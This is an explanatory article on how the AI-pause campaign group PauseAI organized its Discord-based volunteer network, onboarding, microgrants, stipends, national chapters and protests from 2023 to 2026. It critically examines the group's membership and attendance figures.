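# How PauseAI built its chapters and volunteer network, 2023 to 2025

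## How PauseAI began and ran itself through a Discord server

PauseAI is a campaign group that asks governments to sign an international treaty pausing the training of the most powerful AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. By the end of 2025, volunteers, most of them new to campaigning, were running chapters under its name in more than a dozen countries. Two organizations share that name. PauseAI Global, a Dutch foundation, runs the main website and supports the national chapters and many of the city groups. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is legally and financially separate. Much of the record of the network's growth comes from PauseAI itself, and its figures for members and volunteers need to be read with particular care.

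The idea for PauseAI came from an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Meindertsma saw nobody making a sustained effort to bring about such a pause, according to Will Petillo, who later led the team that welcomes new volunteers and who spoke to Haimes in *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, a podcast episode recorded in May 2025. Meindertsma put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, as Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in *Pause AI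 and Stop AI*.

The first protest took place on 23 May 2023 outside a Microsoft office in Brussels, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to speak. PauseAI (2023) demanded a government summit on AI risks and a pause until the world was ready, and told people to sign up on Discord. In another podcast, *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it*, Meindertsma told Greenberg (2024) that seven people came. Politico, whose reporter he had invited, seems to have counted five, judging by its article's web address. The stunt still worked, because an anti-AI protest was new and Politico wrote about it. Meindertsma told Greenberg that later protests got almost no coverage, so the group shifted towards recruiting people.

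Unlike the 2023 letter, PauseAI asks for a pause with no end date. Models already in use would stay legal, and only the training of the largest new ones would stop, for as long as it took to make AI "provably safe". When Greenberg pressed him on that phrase, Meindertsma conceded that he could not define it exactly and was not convinced that anyone could build such a system. He argued that governments can reverse a pause, but nobody can reverse the arrival of superhuman AI. In a September 2025 newsletter, PauseAI stated the condition more loosely, saying the pause should last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. It also dropped the word "temporary", which some supporters had read as a forecast that the wait would be short.

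### The server and the teams

A Discord server is an online chat space that its owners divide into channels by subject. PauseAI was little more than its Discord server when Petillo joined, perhaps six months after the founding. Meindertsma did most of the work, and Petillo remembered the others mainly chatting and offering moral support. Anyone could join by clicking a link, and could then post in any channel. At a weekly "action meeting", also open to anyone, people reported what they had done since the last one and asked for help. By 2025 the leaders had begun to set up private channels for themselves.

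An informal chat group cannot easily take donations or hire anyone. Around November 2023, PauseAI discussed which legal form to adopt in a thread on the server. The thread's author, who lived in the Netherlands, proposed a Dutch *stichting* (foundation) rather than a *vereniging* (an association with members). He expected PauseAI to need separate entities in several countries, partly to simplify hiring, and a central body to coordinate them. PauseAI's *Legal Information* says that Stichting PauseAI was founded on 13 February 2024, has had charitable tax status since that day, and has an unpaid board of three chaired by Meindertsma. A Dutch foundation has a board but no members, according to *Foundation* on the Dutch government's business site, so people who "joined PauseAI" gained no vote or legal standing in the body that held the money.

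PauseAI still ran almost entirely on volunteers. In an early planning note, it described this as partly an advantage, because it felt grassroots and avoided jealousy between paid and unpaid people, but also as a limit on what the group could achieve. To address that limit, *Teams & Vacancies*, a PauseAI Discord thread from about April 2024, proposed a clearer hierarchy to keep people accountable. Some teams already met regularly, but newcomers could not easily see which teams existed, and the volunteers who greeted them had no list of vacancies to point to.

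Each team came to have a leader, a Discord channel, a Google Drive folder and a "Team Document" setting out its responsibilities and working methods, according to PauseAI's guide to its organization. Volunteers joined a team by writing to its leader. PauseAI kept its lists of volunteers and their duties in Airtable, an online database. Some teams tracked tasks in Trello, and designers made flyers from a shared template in Figma. This arrangement required no office and little money, but volunteers had to be comfortable with Discord, and some were not. In PauseAI's *Alternative to Discord*, a thread from about July 2024, a volunteer argued that the best tool was the one that recruits would not find overwhelming and abandon, and opened a Telegram channel to test this. Some local groups settled on WhatsApp, but the central network stayed on Discord.

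Old copies of the teams page show that PauseAI soon had more teams than people to lead them. Several copies come from undated test builds of the website that were online by October or November 2024, so their exact order is uncertain. In what looks like the earliest, PauseAI listed six teams: mass mobilization, social media, press, onboarding, project management and data science. In another, it listed sixteen, including one to gather a million signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's formal petition procedure. Ten people led those sixteen teams. Felix De Simone led three, covering lobbying, local organizers and the oversight of all the other teams, and in the version that PauseAI had online by November he also led the press team.

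Two further copies, with nineteen and thirteen entries, list one communications team in place of press and social media, and no longer include the petition team. The longer copy adds a team of artists and a corporate campaign, but marks the team that was supposed to make it easy for new members to take action as "on ice". The shorter copy leaves out that team, data science and the corporate campaign.

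By February 2026 PauseAI was down to five working teams (onboarding, microgrants, Discord, communications and software) plus two groups of leaders. Lobbying and protest were no longer listed because they had moved elsewhere. In a description of its structure saved in March 2026, PauseAI directed anyone interested in protests, meetups or lobbying to their local chapter. The central organisation kept three volunteer teams, for operations, onboarding and communications, each under a paid staff member. PauseAI's pages were inconsistent, however. On a test copy of the teams page from April, operations was the only working team listed. The lists are better evidence of the general direction than of who was doing what in a given month.

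### From the sign-up form to a first task

"Onboarding" is PauseAI's term for the steps that take a new sign-up to a first task, a team or a local group. At first, volunteers did this through private messages. Under an early instruction, *Welcoming onboarding new members DMs*, they were to chat with each new member about motives and skills, then add a waving-hand emoji in a hidden channel to show others that someone had made contact.

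In the later process, a newcomer filled in the form on the website or signed up as a volunteer on Discord, and software automatically alerted the onboarding team. A team member then wrote to the newcomer and offered a one-to-one call. During or after the call, the team member asked the newcomer to take part in an existing local group, start a new one, or join one of the central teams. In 2024 PauseAI advertised the greeter's job at two to four hours a week.

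Two of the three requests led people from the server into groups that met in person, and a newcomer in a city with no group might start one. But the process was clumsy. Petillo told Haimes in May 2025 that finding a local group often meant joining Discord first and having someone direct you to the right page, and that PauseAI was still working on a public directory.

Most people never got as far as the call. Petillo would send a friendly message to people who had ticked the box offering help, asking what had brought them there, and he estimated that about 5% replied. No log supports that figure, but he was volunteering close to full time on this task. He did not blame those who didn't reply, many of whom had only come to look around. The calls could be odd, and one person opened by asking whether PauseAI was a cult, but they sometimes visibly helped people. He most liked talking to someone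 in despair about AI and watching their mood lift as they learned what an ordinary citizen could do.

By early 2026 PauseAI had added group meetings to its onboarding. Its joining page invited new sign-ups to a Community Welcome Meeting or a local social event, and asked onboarding volunteers to host a welcome call every fortnight. One-to-one calls remained only as something the follow-up "may include". Group calls save volunteers time, since an hour-long call takes an hour whether three people come or thirty, but recruits probably lose the personal conversation that Petillo thought did the most good. The server itself remained open to all, but PauseAI had tightened access to the working channels. According to its *Join the Operations Team*, a recruit had to complete the form and confirm a volunteer agreement to receive the Discord role needed to open that team's channel.

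### How many people

PauseAI has published several headcounts, and they do not measure the same thing.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| By October 2024 | over 1,500 | people on the Discord server |
| Late 2024 | about 2,000 | "members", undefined |
| Late 2024 | 100 | registered volunteers |
| September 2025 | over 600 | "members", undefined |
| 2026 | about 200 a month | applications to volunteer |

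PauseAI almost certainly did not lose two-thirds of its people in a year, even though the "members" figure it gave fell from 2,000 to just over 600. The 2,000 comes from *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, a PauseAI fundraising page, where one donor guessed in the comments that "members" meant people on Discord. The guess fits the 1,500 that PauseAI was giving for the server at about the same time. In September 2025 PauseAI reported over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. It again did not define "members", but it must have been using a narrower definition, perhaps people who had completed a form. The foundation has no legal members, so there is no register to check the figures against. The hundred registered volunteers of 2024 are the most meaningful of the early numbers, though registering does not show that someone did any work.

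The 2026 figure is a monthly rate, so it can't be compared with a total at a given date. Two hundred applications a month would come to 2,400 a year, but if the reply rate is anywhere near Petillo's 5%, few of those applicants end up with a task. PauseAI has also been slow to update old numbers. In February 2026 its teams page still gave "over 1500" for the server, and in March PauseAI was still telling donors that more than 1,000 people had joined, a line from 2024.

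PauseAI's leaders have since admitted that they had no way of tracking participation before 2026. Their first real figures came from a campaign that year in which supporters used an online tool to email their representatives. As a result, nobody can say how many people were active in a given month from 2023 to 2025, or whether the changes to onboarding helped.

### Twenty leaders and a paid team

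The network's informality made it inexpensive to run but hard to direct. Its current leaders say that a leadership group of around twenty used to set the direction, with different members attending each meeting. Decisions were scattered across a sprawling Discord server.

In September 2025 PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute that allowed it to advertise four paid posts. In December 2025 a paid executive team of three took over: Maxime Fournes as chief executive, Irina Tavera as organizing director and Jonathan Moody as communications director. Fournes had led the onboarding team in 2024 and spent two years as an unpaid organizer, mostly building the French chapter. Meindertsma stayed on as chair of the board, which approves strategy and the annual budget but keeps out of daily operations.

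Experienced volunteers moved to an advisory council, which meets monthly and by invitation. They may argue against a proposal, but they accept the executives' decision once it is made. The executives record each significant decision in Notion, a shared online workspace, with the date, the reason and the decision-maker's name. People still talk on Discord. The change of leadership also brought in a federation of chapters under common rules.

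The new structure could plausibly fix the problem, but the account of what was wrong comes from the people who replaced the old arrangement, and no outsider has checked whether decisions are now faster or better. They concede that the most visible successes of early 2026 came from the chapters and rested largely on plans made before the new structure. The new structure also costs more. PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and that it now needs at least $300,000 a year to fund the executive team and two annual training conferences. In mid-2026 it had only enough money to last until October.

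### The open server under scrutiny

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home in San Francisco with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. He had been on PauseAI's Discord server for about two years and had posted 34 messages there. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

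Within days, PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said that Moreno-Gama had held no role, joined no campaign and attended no event. None of his messages had explicitly called for violence, although moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, the usual practice after a ban, but colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might want them. Discord also banned him, for "off-platform behavior", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026).

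PauseAI defended its open server. It argued that no organization can predict what everyone who joins a public forum will do, and that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Elmore told Goldman that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organizing, that the suspect "didn't get any further in onboarding", and that PauseAI vets its volunteers.

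Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, criticized the message more than the moderation. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom", and that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it too easy to lump groups that want regulation together with people who want to destroy technology. He also thought that ignoring such groups' concerns breeds resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on their mere existence.

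Thirty-four messages in two years cannot show that the server radicalized anyone, and Weiss-Blatt's argument would also apply to someone who had read books about AI risk and never heard of PauseAI. But PauseAI's defence that a movement restrains desperate people also has a gap, because it depends on someone in the movement talking to them. Vetting begins only when somebody asks to volunteer, so it does not reach people who only chat. If Petillo's estimate is even roughly right, most people who joined the server, including most of those who offered to help, never had that conversation.

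## Microgrants and stipends for local organizers

Volunteers who took on a task often needed money for it or could not do much unpaid work. PauseAI first offered microgrants, which were small one-off payments for defined projects. It announced the scheme on its Discord server on 6 March 2024, judging by the thread's ID number, which encodes the time of posting. PauseAI explained that many members needed "some form of income, even for part-time projects".

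Each grant was to be under €1,000. PauseAI suggested using the money for a session of emailing politicians, a survey to test campaign messages, a draft policy, a newspaper opinion piece, videos or improvements to the website. To apply, a volunteer described the project in a public forum on the server, named a sum and tagged the microgrants team. A team member then replied privately to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. Volunteers were normally paid after finishing the work. PauseAI would discuss paying up front but did not want that to become the default. Paying afterwards protected a small fund from unfinished projects, but it was less suited to volunteers with upfront expenses, such as hiring a hall.

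The fund started with €20,000. PauseAI put in half, out of a grant from Lightspeed Grants, a fast-moving fund for work on risks to humanity's future. Greg Colbourn, a private donor, promised the other half. If every grant had been close to the maximum, the money would have covered about twenty projects.

By November 2024 PauseAI was reporting more than €40,000 in funded microgrant projects, twice the original pot. At under €1,000 each, that would mean more than forty projects. No public list of them appears to exist, so outsiders cannot check the number, see which projects were finished or compare the results with the cost. Applicants made their requests in public, but the team decided on them in private conversations. In June 2026 PauseAI's website still gave the same €40,000 total, next to the same bank balance of about €90,000. PauseAI probably hadn't updated the page, though it may have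 awarded almost nothing in the year and a half between.

By 2026 PauseAI had rewritten the rules:

| | March 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size | under €1,000 | under €2,000 |
| Request | post in a public forum | application form |
| Conditions for applying | none stated | sign-up through the website and a signed volunteer agreement |
| Decision | one-to-one conversation | organizing director and chief executive, within a month |
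| Written terms | none stated | signed grant letter with purpose, amount, expected results and timetable |
| Payment | usually on completion | usually in advance |
| Afterwards | nothing stated | report and any receipts within a month |

Paying in advance helps volunteers without savings, but PauseAI loses the money if a project fails, which probably explains much of the paperwork. Under the newer rules, a newcomer with a good idea can no longer get quick approval in a chat. PauseAI prefers applicants who have already contributed, and it refuses a second grant to anyone who did not complete and report on the first. A chapter must also sign a memorandum of understanding before applying.

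The purpose of the grants also narrowed. In 2024 PauseAI was willing to pay an event's organizer a fee. Its later sample event budget includes only a venue, food, drinks and materials, and PauseAI says that microgrants are not meant to pay for regular, continuing work. It directs people who want support for such work to a separate volunteer stipend.

### Eight hours a week for €2,100 a year

A microgrant could pay for one event, but a local group needs somebody to keep organizing them. In late 2024 PauseAI sought donations on Manifund, a website where projects raise money in public, to offer local organizers €2,100 a year each for volunteering eight hours a week. It chose that sum because it was the most an organization could give a volunteer tax-free under Dutch law. In return, each organizer would hold at least six events a year, including three "impact-focused" ones, such as a protest,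 a letter-writing session or an afternoon handing out flyers. The goal was €42,000, enough to pay for twenty organizers for one year.

Eight hours a week comes to 416 hours a year, so the stipend works out at about €5 an hour, or €350 for each required event. An organizer would keep less than that. In later rules for the scheme, PauseAI said that the stipend had to cover travel, materials and events as well as the volunteer's time, and that PauseAI could not legally reimburse anything more. An organizer who spent €50 on each of six events would be left with €1,800, or about €4.30 an hour. The payment is tax-free only in the Netherlands, and volunteers elsewhere have to deal with their own tax authorities.

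The €350 figure is even less informative. It excludes the time PauseAI's central team would spend on materials and support, and it isn't adjusted for attendance, so three people with flyers count as much as a large protest. It also counts events as the organizer's only work. An organizer who held only the required six would have 69 hours for each, and would presumably spend most of that time finding people, answering messages and keeping the group together.

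Several commenters on the appeal thought it was a reasonable bet. Michaël Trazzi, who later went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, made a small donation and called €2,100 cheap for what a volunteer could do in a year. But he could find few PauseAI protests in 2024 and doubted that any had drawn a hundred people to one place. Michael Dickens, another donor, thought it was too early to say whether PauseAI was doing a good job. He gave because he thought public advocacy was neglected and saw no other group doing it.

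PauseAI named three risks in the appeal. Organizers might misunderstand what it expected of them and do the wrong things or too little. They might lose the initiative that made them useful if PauseAI controlled them too tightly. Some might also misrepresent the dangers of AI and turn the public against the whole subject if PauseAI didn't vet them carefully enough. Loosening control tends to make bad messaging more likely, and PauseAI proposed to manage both risks by giving organizers materials and guidance. Lucie Philippon, who otherwise praised PauseAI, wrote in the comments that the French chapter was already putting out "very click-baity and somewhat misleading messages", but she gave no examples.

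The later rules, which PauseAI had on a test copy of its website by May 2026, put more emphasis on supervision. They offer €175 a month, the same yearly rate as before, but for six months at a time. PauseAI dropped the quota of events and asked recipients to meet every month with its organizing director or the head of their national chapter. Its central leadership chooses the recipients and can end the stipend of anyone who breaks the agreement. The scheme is no longer only for local organizers, but it excludes US citizens and residents because PauseAI US manages its own volunteers.

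A monthly conversation is probably a better check than a quota, which an organizer could meet with six badly attended events. The conversation also addresses the first risk, that people do not know what PauseAI wants from them. But it takes staff time every month for each recipient, which is a large overhead on a payment of €175.

### Two appeals and one large donor

The stipend appeal received $703, about a third of one stipend, from Manifund's *EA Community Choice*. The programme added matching funds to donations for projects popular in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources.

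Then Colbourn gave $90,000, less Manifund's fees. This was roughly twice the goal and enough to pay for all twenty stipends. He had already given one Bitcoin to PauseAI US and said he meant to give PauseAI Global a similar amount. In his view, humanity's survival over the next five to ten years depended on a global moratorium, and there was "no point being rich when the world ends". He described the donation as general funding that would fill the stipend fund and help PauseAI hire staff.

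PauseAI does not seem to have published how many of the twenty stipends it awarded or what the recipients did. The appeal shows that PauseAI could raise the money, but it is unclear whether the stipends produced more events or stronger groups.

PauseAI told donors in the same appeal that about 80% of its funding came from individuals. The percentage does not show how many individuals gave, so the base of supporters may not have been broad. Colbourn had promised half the first microgrant pot, and his later gift alone was about as large as the bank balance that PauseAI reported in November 2024.

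A year later, in December 2025, PauseAI sought stipend money from a wider group through an appeal called *PauseAI's Little Helpers*, which included short videos about its volunteers. It aimed to raise €21,000 for at least ten stipends throughout 2026. The yearly rate was unchanged, but the number of stipends it hoped to fund had halved. According to the appeal, €175 a month could allow someone with only a few spare hours at weekends to "dedicate real time" to the cause. That may be true of students, or of volunteers in countries with low living costs, but it seems less likely for people with a job and rent to pay. Eight hours a week is about 35 hours a month, and few people in western Europe could give up that much paid work for €175. For them, the stipend may mainly cover the expenses of organizing.

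By 18 January 2026, PauseAI had recorded €10,607.84 from 46 donations on its fundraising page, an average of about €230. Some donors had promised to match other people's gifts until the total reached €21,000. If the recorded amount excludes their share, the appeal raised just over €21,200 and met its goal. This seems likelier, since the recorded amount is almost exactly half the target. If it includes the matching money, PauseAI had enough for five stipends. The page may also have left out some large gifts, which PauseAI had encouraged donors to make by bank transfer.

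### The wider budget and the October deadline

By then PauseAI was also hiring local leaders. In September 2025 it received a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which it called a "significant boost" without giving a figure in the announcement. It advertised four posts, for leaders of the British and French chapters, a policy director and a community manager. In its plans of November 2024, PauseAI had put off financing local chapters until it had at least 500,000 in new funding. It had about €90,000 in the bank at the time, and expected to hire an organizing director and spend the rest on microgrants. The stipends seem to have been a way to support local leaders before PauseAI could afford to pay any of them properly.

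PauseAI has reported only one microgrant total, €40,000 for 2024. That is less than a tenth of the $600,000 it gives as the upper limit of its spending from 2023 to mid-2026. Donors to the stipend appeals had no annual accounts to consult, because the foundation's first accounting period ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025. PauseAI promised a report within six months of the period's end. Even full accounts for that period would not cover spending in 2023, before the foundation existed, or in the first half of 2026.

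PauseAI's donation page lists microgrants and stipends first among the things donors pay for, but most of the money it was seeking by mid-2026 was for staff. It expected to offer substantial start-up money to new chapters only with about $1 million a year, more than three times the $300,000 it needed to survive. That budget would also fund two regional organizers and a professional fundraiser. With $3.5 million, it would increase its support for chapters roughly tenfold. Ten stipends cost less than a tenth of the $300,000 minimum, so cancelling them would have done little to close the funding gap.

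A volunteer who began a six-month stipend in May 2026 would have been due the last payment in October, when PauseAI expected to run out of money. One reader of its mid-2026 appeal asked how PauseAI was telling chapter organizers about this, since people who put in long hours would want to know whether the central organization would survive. The chapters could continue for a time without it, but some were also short of money. PauseAI UK had about three months of funding left that summer.

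One critic who commented on the appeal, titled *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, raised an objection that had little to do with the budget. The critic refused to give PauseAI Global any money while it shared a name with PauseAI US and did not explain how closely the two had worked at the start. The groups were legally separate, but PauseAI Global still lost at least one possible donor because of the American group's reputation. Volunteers from the Australian chapter defended the appeal, and one said PauseAI Global's advice and materials had helped a small group of beginners approach politicians.

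PauseAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it found the money by October. The wider shortage continued into late November, when Gates (2026), in the roundup *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described grassroots groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates wanted new money to reach them within weeks and warned that groups short of funds can become too cautious to take opportunities. Gates had founded a grassroots group, and most of the organizations in the roundup wrote their own entries, so the roundup is more a joint appeal than an independent assessment.

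## National chapters in Britain, France and Germany

PauseAI could not afford to pay local leaders in its first two years, so it published instructions for founding a chapter and helped whoever followed them. In its guide to national groups, PauseAI tells a founder to begin by describing the plan in a new project thread on the Discord server. The founder then contacts the central "Oversight team", which can help with money and materials and sets up an email address with the country's name in it. Next, the founder adapts a logo and flyers from shared templates and sets up a website. The founder can wait for PauseAI to translate its own site, copy that site's code and translate the copy, or build a new site, as the French chapter did.

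After that, the founder starts a group chat on a locally popular app, opens social media accounts and looks for recruits, beginning with people already interested in AI safety or effective altruism. PauseAI recommends a launch event modeled on the one Maxime Fournes organized in France. The founder rents a good venue a few months ahead, invites speakers, journalists and possible volunteers, and reclaims the cost from PauseAI. The new chapter can then move on to workshops, lobbying, press work, protests and flyering at student fairs.

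PauseAI Global offered to handle newsletter sign-ups, onboarding and the Discord server for the chapters. It also supplied flyers and coaching, and chapters could apply for microgrants. In return, it expected them to follow its strategy, adapted to their country, and to raise money of their own. It described its oversight as "coaching and monitoring", but its guide included no test for founders and no penalty for chapters that departed from the strategy.

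A city group needs less than a national chapter. In its guide to local organizing, PauseAI asks for a chat group with an invitation link, which moderators add to the website, a partner to share the work, and then a plan with numerical targets. In the sample plan, an American organizer who hopes to win over members of Congress aims for ten newspaper pieces, 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents. According to the guide, the best recruits are often friends, classmates and colleagues, and every approach should include a specific request, such as an invitation to a meeting at the library at seven the next evening. The organizer and each new volunteer decide in a one-to-one conversation what the volunteer will do. Group meetings last about an hour and end with everyone naming a task for the next one.

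Some of PauseAI's advice to organizers clearly comes from experience. It warns them that a street address is not enough for an event inside a large building, because a surprising number of newcomers give up when they cannot find the table. It also expects groups to lose people once the first excitement fades, and suggests giving volunteers a say in the plans, matching tasks to what they enjoy, holding purely social events and recruiting continuously. PauseAI has not published how many groups have failed, but its leaders acknowledge that some ended when one or two central people became busy or moved away.

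### Britain

The first British protest, in 2023, had two participants, Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller. They set up a table outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Valentine Jones in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. Two years later, Miller was still running the chapter largely by himself, and none of its protests had drawn 50 people. Miller (2026) recalled in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that this changed around June 2025, when he began spending most of his time on the chapter.

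In August 2025 the chapter published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking promises about testing and openness that AI developers had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. By September, 60 politicians from more than ten parties had signed it, and the total later reached 63. Time magazine covered the letter and established that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have influenced that decision, but Google may have planned to give access anyway.

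Signing a letter commits a politician to little, so the chapter's later dealings with Parliament are a better measure of its influence. In December 2025 it helped to organize a debate in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. When a commenter asked what this had achieved, Miller said he believed three MPs had used the chapter's notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed one of its amendments to a cybersecurity bill. Miller also conceded that a film screening in Parliament that October had attracted only two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff. The chapter had won one active ally and a few friendly contacts, a respectable result for a group of its size but far less than the lobbying force Miller hoped to build.

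He said that in mid-2026 about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked. One of his scenarios for success requires 10,000 dedicated volunteers. He put the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society at about 20% with the existing staff and 50% with a staff of ten.

Until 2026 the chapter was a division of PauseAI Global, which paid all its costs, and it did not seek donations. Those costs had reached about £100,000 a year when PauseAI began asking chapters to become separate legal bodies and raise their own money. In early June 2026 Miller wrote that PauseAI Global could pay only until the end of the month. Six days later he had raised about £5,000, enough for less than three weeks. The chapter seems to have found more soon afterwards, since at another point that summer it had enough money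 for about three months.

### France and Germany

Fournes had worked in deep learning for about ten years when he decided that the race to build superhuman AI was the most urgent danger of his time. He worked unpaid for two years, mostly on the French chapter. By mid-2026 the chapter had more than a hundred paying members, which is better evidence of commitment than two thousand Discord sign-ups. It also employed its own staff and had started ten local groups since December. PauseAI calls it the first chapter able to support itself.

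The chapter could also run campaigns by itself. Before the 2026 municipal elections it collected pledges on AI safety from candidates. For a campaign about jobs it ran a public survey that Le Monde reported on, brought in six partner organizations and held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities. These figures come from a fundraising appeal that Fournes co-wrote as chief executive, so he was describing his own work to donors. His approach would also be hard to copy, because few people can go two years without pay. In September 2025 PauseAI advertised paid posts for chapter leaders, which should make the job less dependent on private savings.

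The German chapter put more effort into helping city groups survive the loss of a leader. A potential leader emerged among the volunteers, or the chapter found one through effective altruism and AI safety circles. A full-time volunteer responsible for local groups planned the first event with that person, travelled to the city and helped with flyers and online publicity. The new group then joined a monthly call with the others, and the chapter tracked its performance in a shared table. Groups could use ready-made meeting topics and activities, but many preferred to try their own, and the chapter repeated those that worked.

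This should protect a city group if its founder leaves, though the system still depends on someone being free to travel around Germany unpaid. The German chapter has also briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, by PauseAI's count, and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement urging the government to support "red lines" for AI. PauseAI has not said how many city groups lasted a year, which would be the best test of the German method.

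### PauseCon London

Organizers from these chapters met at PauseCon, a training weekend in Shoreditch, London, on 28 and 29 June 2025. The British chapter ran it on behalf of PauseAI Global. The programme covered community building, social media strategy and digital organizing. AI safety figures such as Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, and the YouTuber Robert Miles gave talks and joined panels. Participants also handed out flyers in the city as practice.

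PauseAI gave the attendance as "over 50" that September, and Miller later put it at around 60. PauseAI UK's event page, *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), lists 96, which probably counts accepted registrations, including people who didn't attend. The lower figures seem more accurate, and the organizers had offered beds for only 50.

The event closed with a protest outside Google DeepMind, where members staged a mock trial of the company over the Seoul promises. Loubser reports in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that one protester had flown in from Philadelphia. Google DeepMind responded that it was committed to developing AI safely and that it continued to update its testing and reporting.

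Miller credits the weekend with giving "renewed purpose" to chapters including Germany's, which later approached the professors. Another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, proposed and paid for a second PauseCon in Brussels. PauseAI planned it for December 2025 but held it in February 2026. About 80 people from fifteen countries attended, and the event included a public conference in the European Parliament. Within weeks, attendees founded a Belgian chapter.

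PauseAI justifies spending scarce money on such weekends by arguing that organizers who train other organizers can expand the network without waiting for the central organization to hire anyone. Chapter leaders are supposed to teach the work to others and help the best of them lead their own groups. PauseAI also argues that people join demanding campaigns mainly through those they already trust. It cites the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 drive to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. The main differences were that those who went more often had friends taking part and previous experience of activism than those who withdrew.

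The chain from London to Brussels to a Belgian chapter fits this theory, but PauseAI chose the examples and has not published what became of the other participants. People who travel to a training weekend are also likely to be the keenest already, and some would have started a chapter without it.

### Counting the London protests

Miller wrote in June 2026 that attendance at British protests had been doubling about every seven months. He called the growth "(very) roughly exponential" and hoped it would continue as AI improved. One commenter, apparently the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, checked this against Miller's chart.

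About 20 people came to a London protest in November 2023 and about 20 to another in May 2024, when PauseAI protested in thirteen countries. In February 2025 Valentine Jones counted around 20 in Parliament Square. The commenter estimated that about 75 attended the PauseCon protest that June, but used 40 when summarizing the trend. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported "just a few dozen" at the June protest and an estimated 300 at the peak of a march through King's Cross on 28 February 2026.

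Going from 20 people to 300 takes just under four doublings. Spread over the 21 and a half months from May 2024, that is one every 5.5 months, faster than Miller claimed. But PauseAI shared the February march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI is already causing, and Miller said the two were there in equal numbers. Counting only PauseAI's half, or 150 people, gives a doubling every 7.4 months. The result changes a great deal with the starting date:

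| First protest counted (about 20 people each) | Doubling time, all 300 marchers | Doubling time, PauseAI's 150 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 7.0 months | 9.5 months |
| May 2024 | 5.5 months | 7.4 months |
| February 2025 | 3.2 months | 4.3 months |

The attendance figures do not fit an exponential curve well, although one can be drawn through any two of them. Attendance was flat for fifteen months and then jumped twice. The first jump came at a protest attached to an international conference, so some of the crowd had travelled to London for the weekend. The second came at a joint march, which Pull the Plug said had drawn 500 people over the whole day.

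Miller largely accepted the criticism. He said he hadn't meant seven months as an exact figure, and that counting a moving crowd was so hard that even the 300 was highly uncertain. He thought 150 was a little low for PauseAI, because it had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many marchers supported both groups. The best evidence for his seven-month figure is PauseAI's sign-ups, which exclude people who registered through Pull the Plug. They rose from just over 100 for June 2025 to 227 for February 2026, which gives a doubling time of about seven months, though again from only two points.

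He said turnout was poor in February 2025 because he had been busy and put far less work into it, and that attendance always depended strongly on the effort spent organizing. That weakens his theory that progress in AI will be the main driver of the movement's growth. The jumps came when he started working on the chapter most of the time and when a second organization helped to recruit, which is better evidence for employing organizers than for an automatic rise in public concern.

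*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported a still higher figure of around 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026. Doubling every seven months from 300 would have produced about 710 by then. However, Mills did not say which city the rally was in, and by November there had been a surge of public alarm largely unrelated to the earlier trend.

### The dispute over small protests

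The low turnout of 2024, which had already troubled Trazzi as a donor, led people to question whether small protests were worth holding. In an online debate, Elmore, of PauseAI US, argued that "small protests are the only way to get to big protests". One critic, who had taken part in campaigns over internet freedom and over a railway station in Germany, did not remember a long run of small protests before the big ones. The critic thought that heavy media coverage usually came first, and that a movement that stayed small for many months was unlikely to start growing. Elmore acknowledged that her San Francisco protests had stayed at about 25 to 40 people, though PauseAI US was by then active in more places.

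Another critic feared that a handful of people with an unfamiliar and alarming message would make the subject look fringe. An experienced PauseAI volunteer disagreed, saying that a quarter to a half of the people who stopped for a flyer were open to the idea of extinction risk or had already heard of it. But people who stop are probably more sympathetic than those who walk past, so this does not show how the public as a whole reacts. Elmore said there was no good dataset on the question, and neither side produced one.

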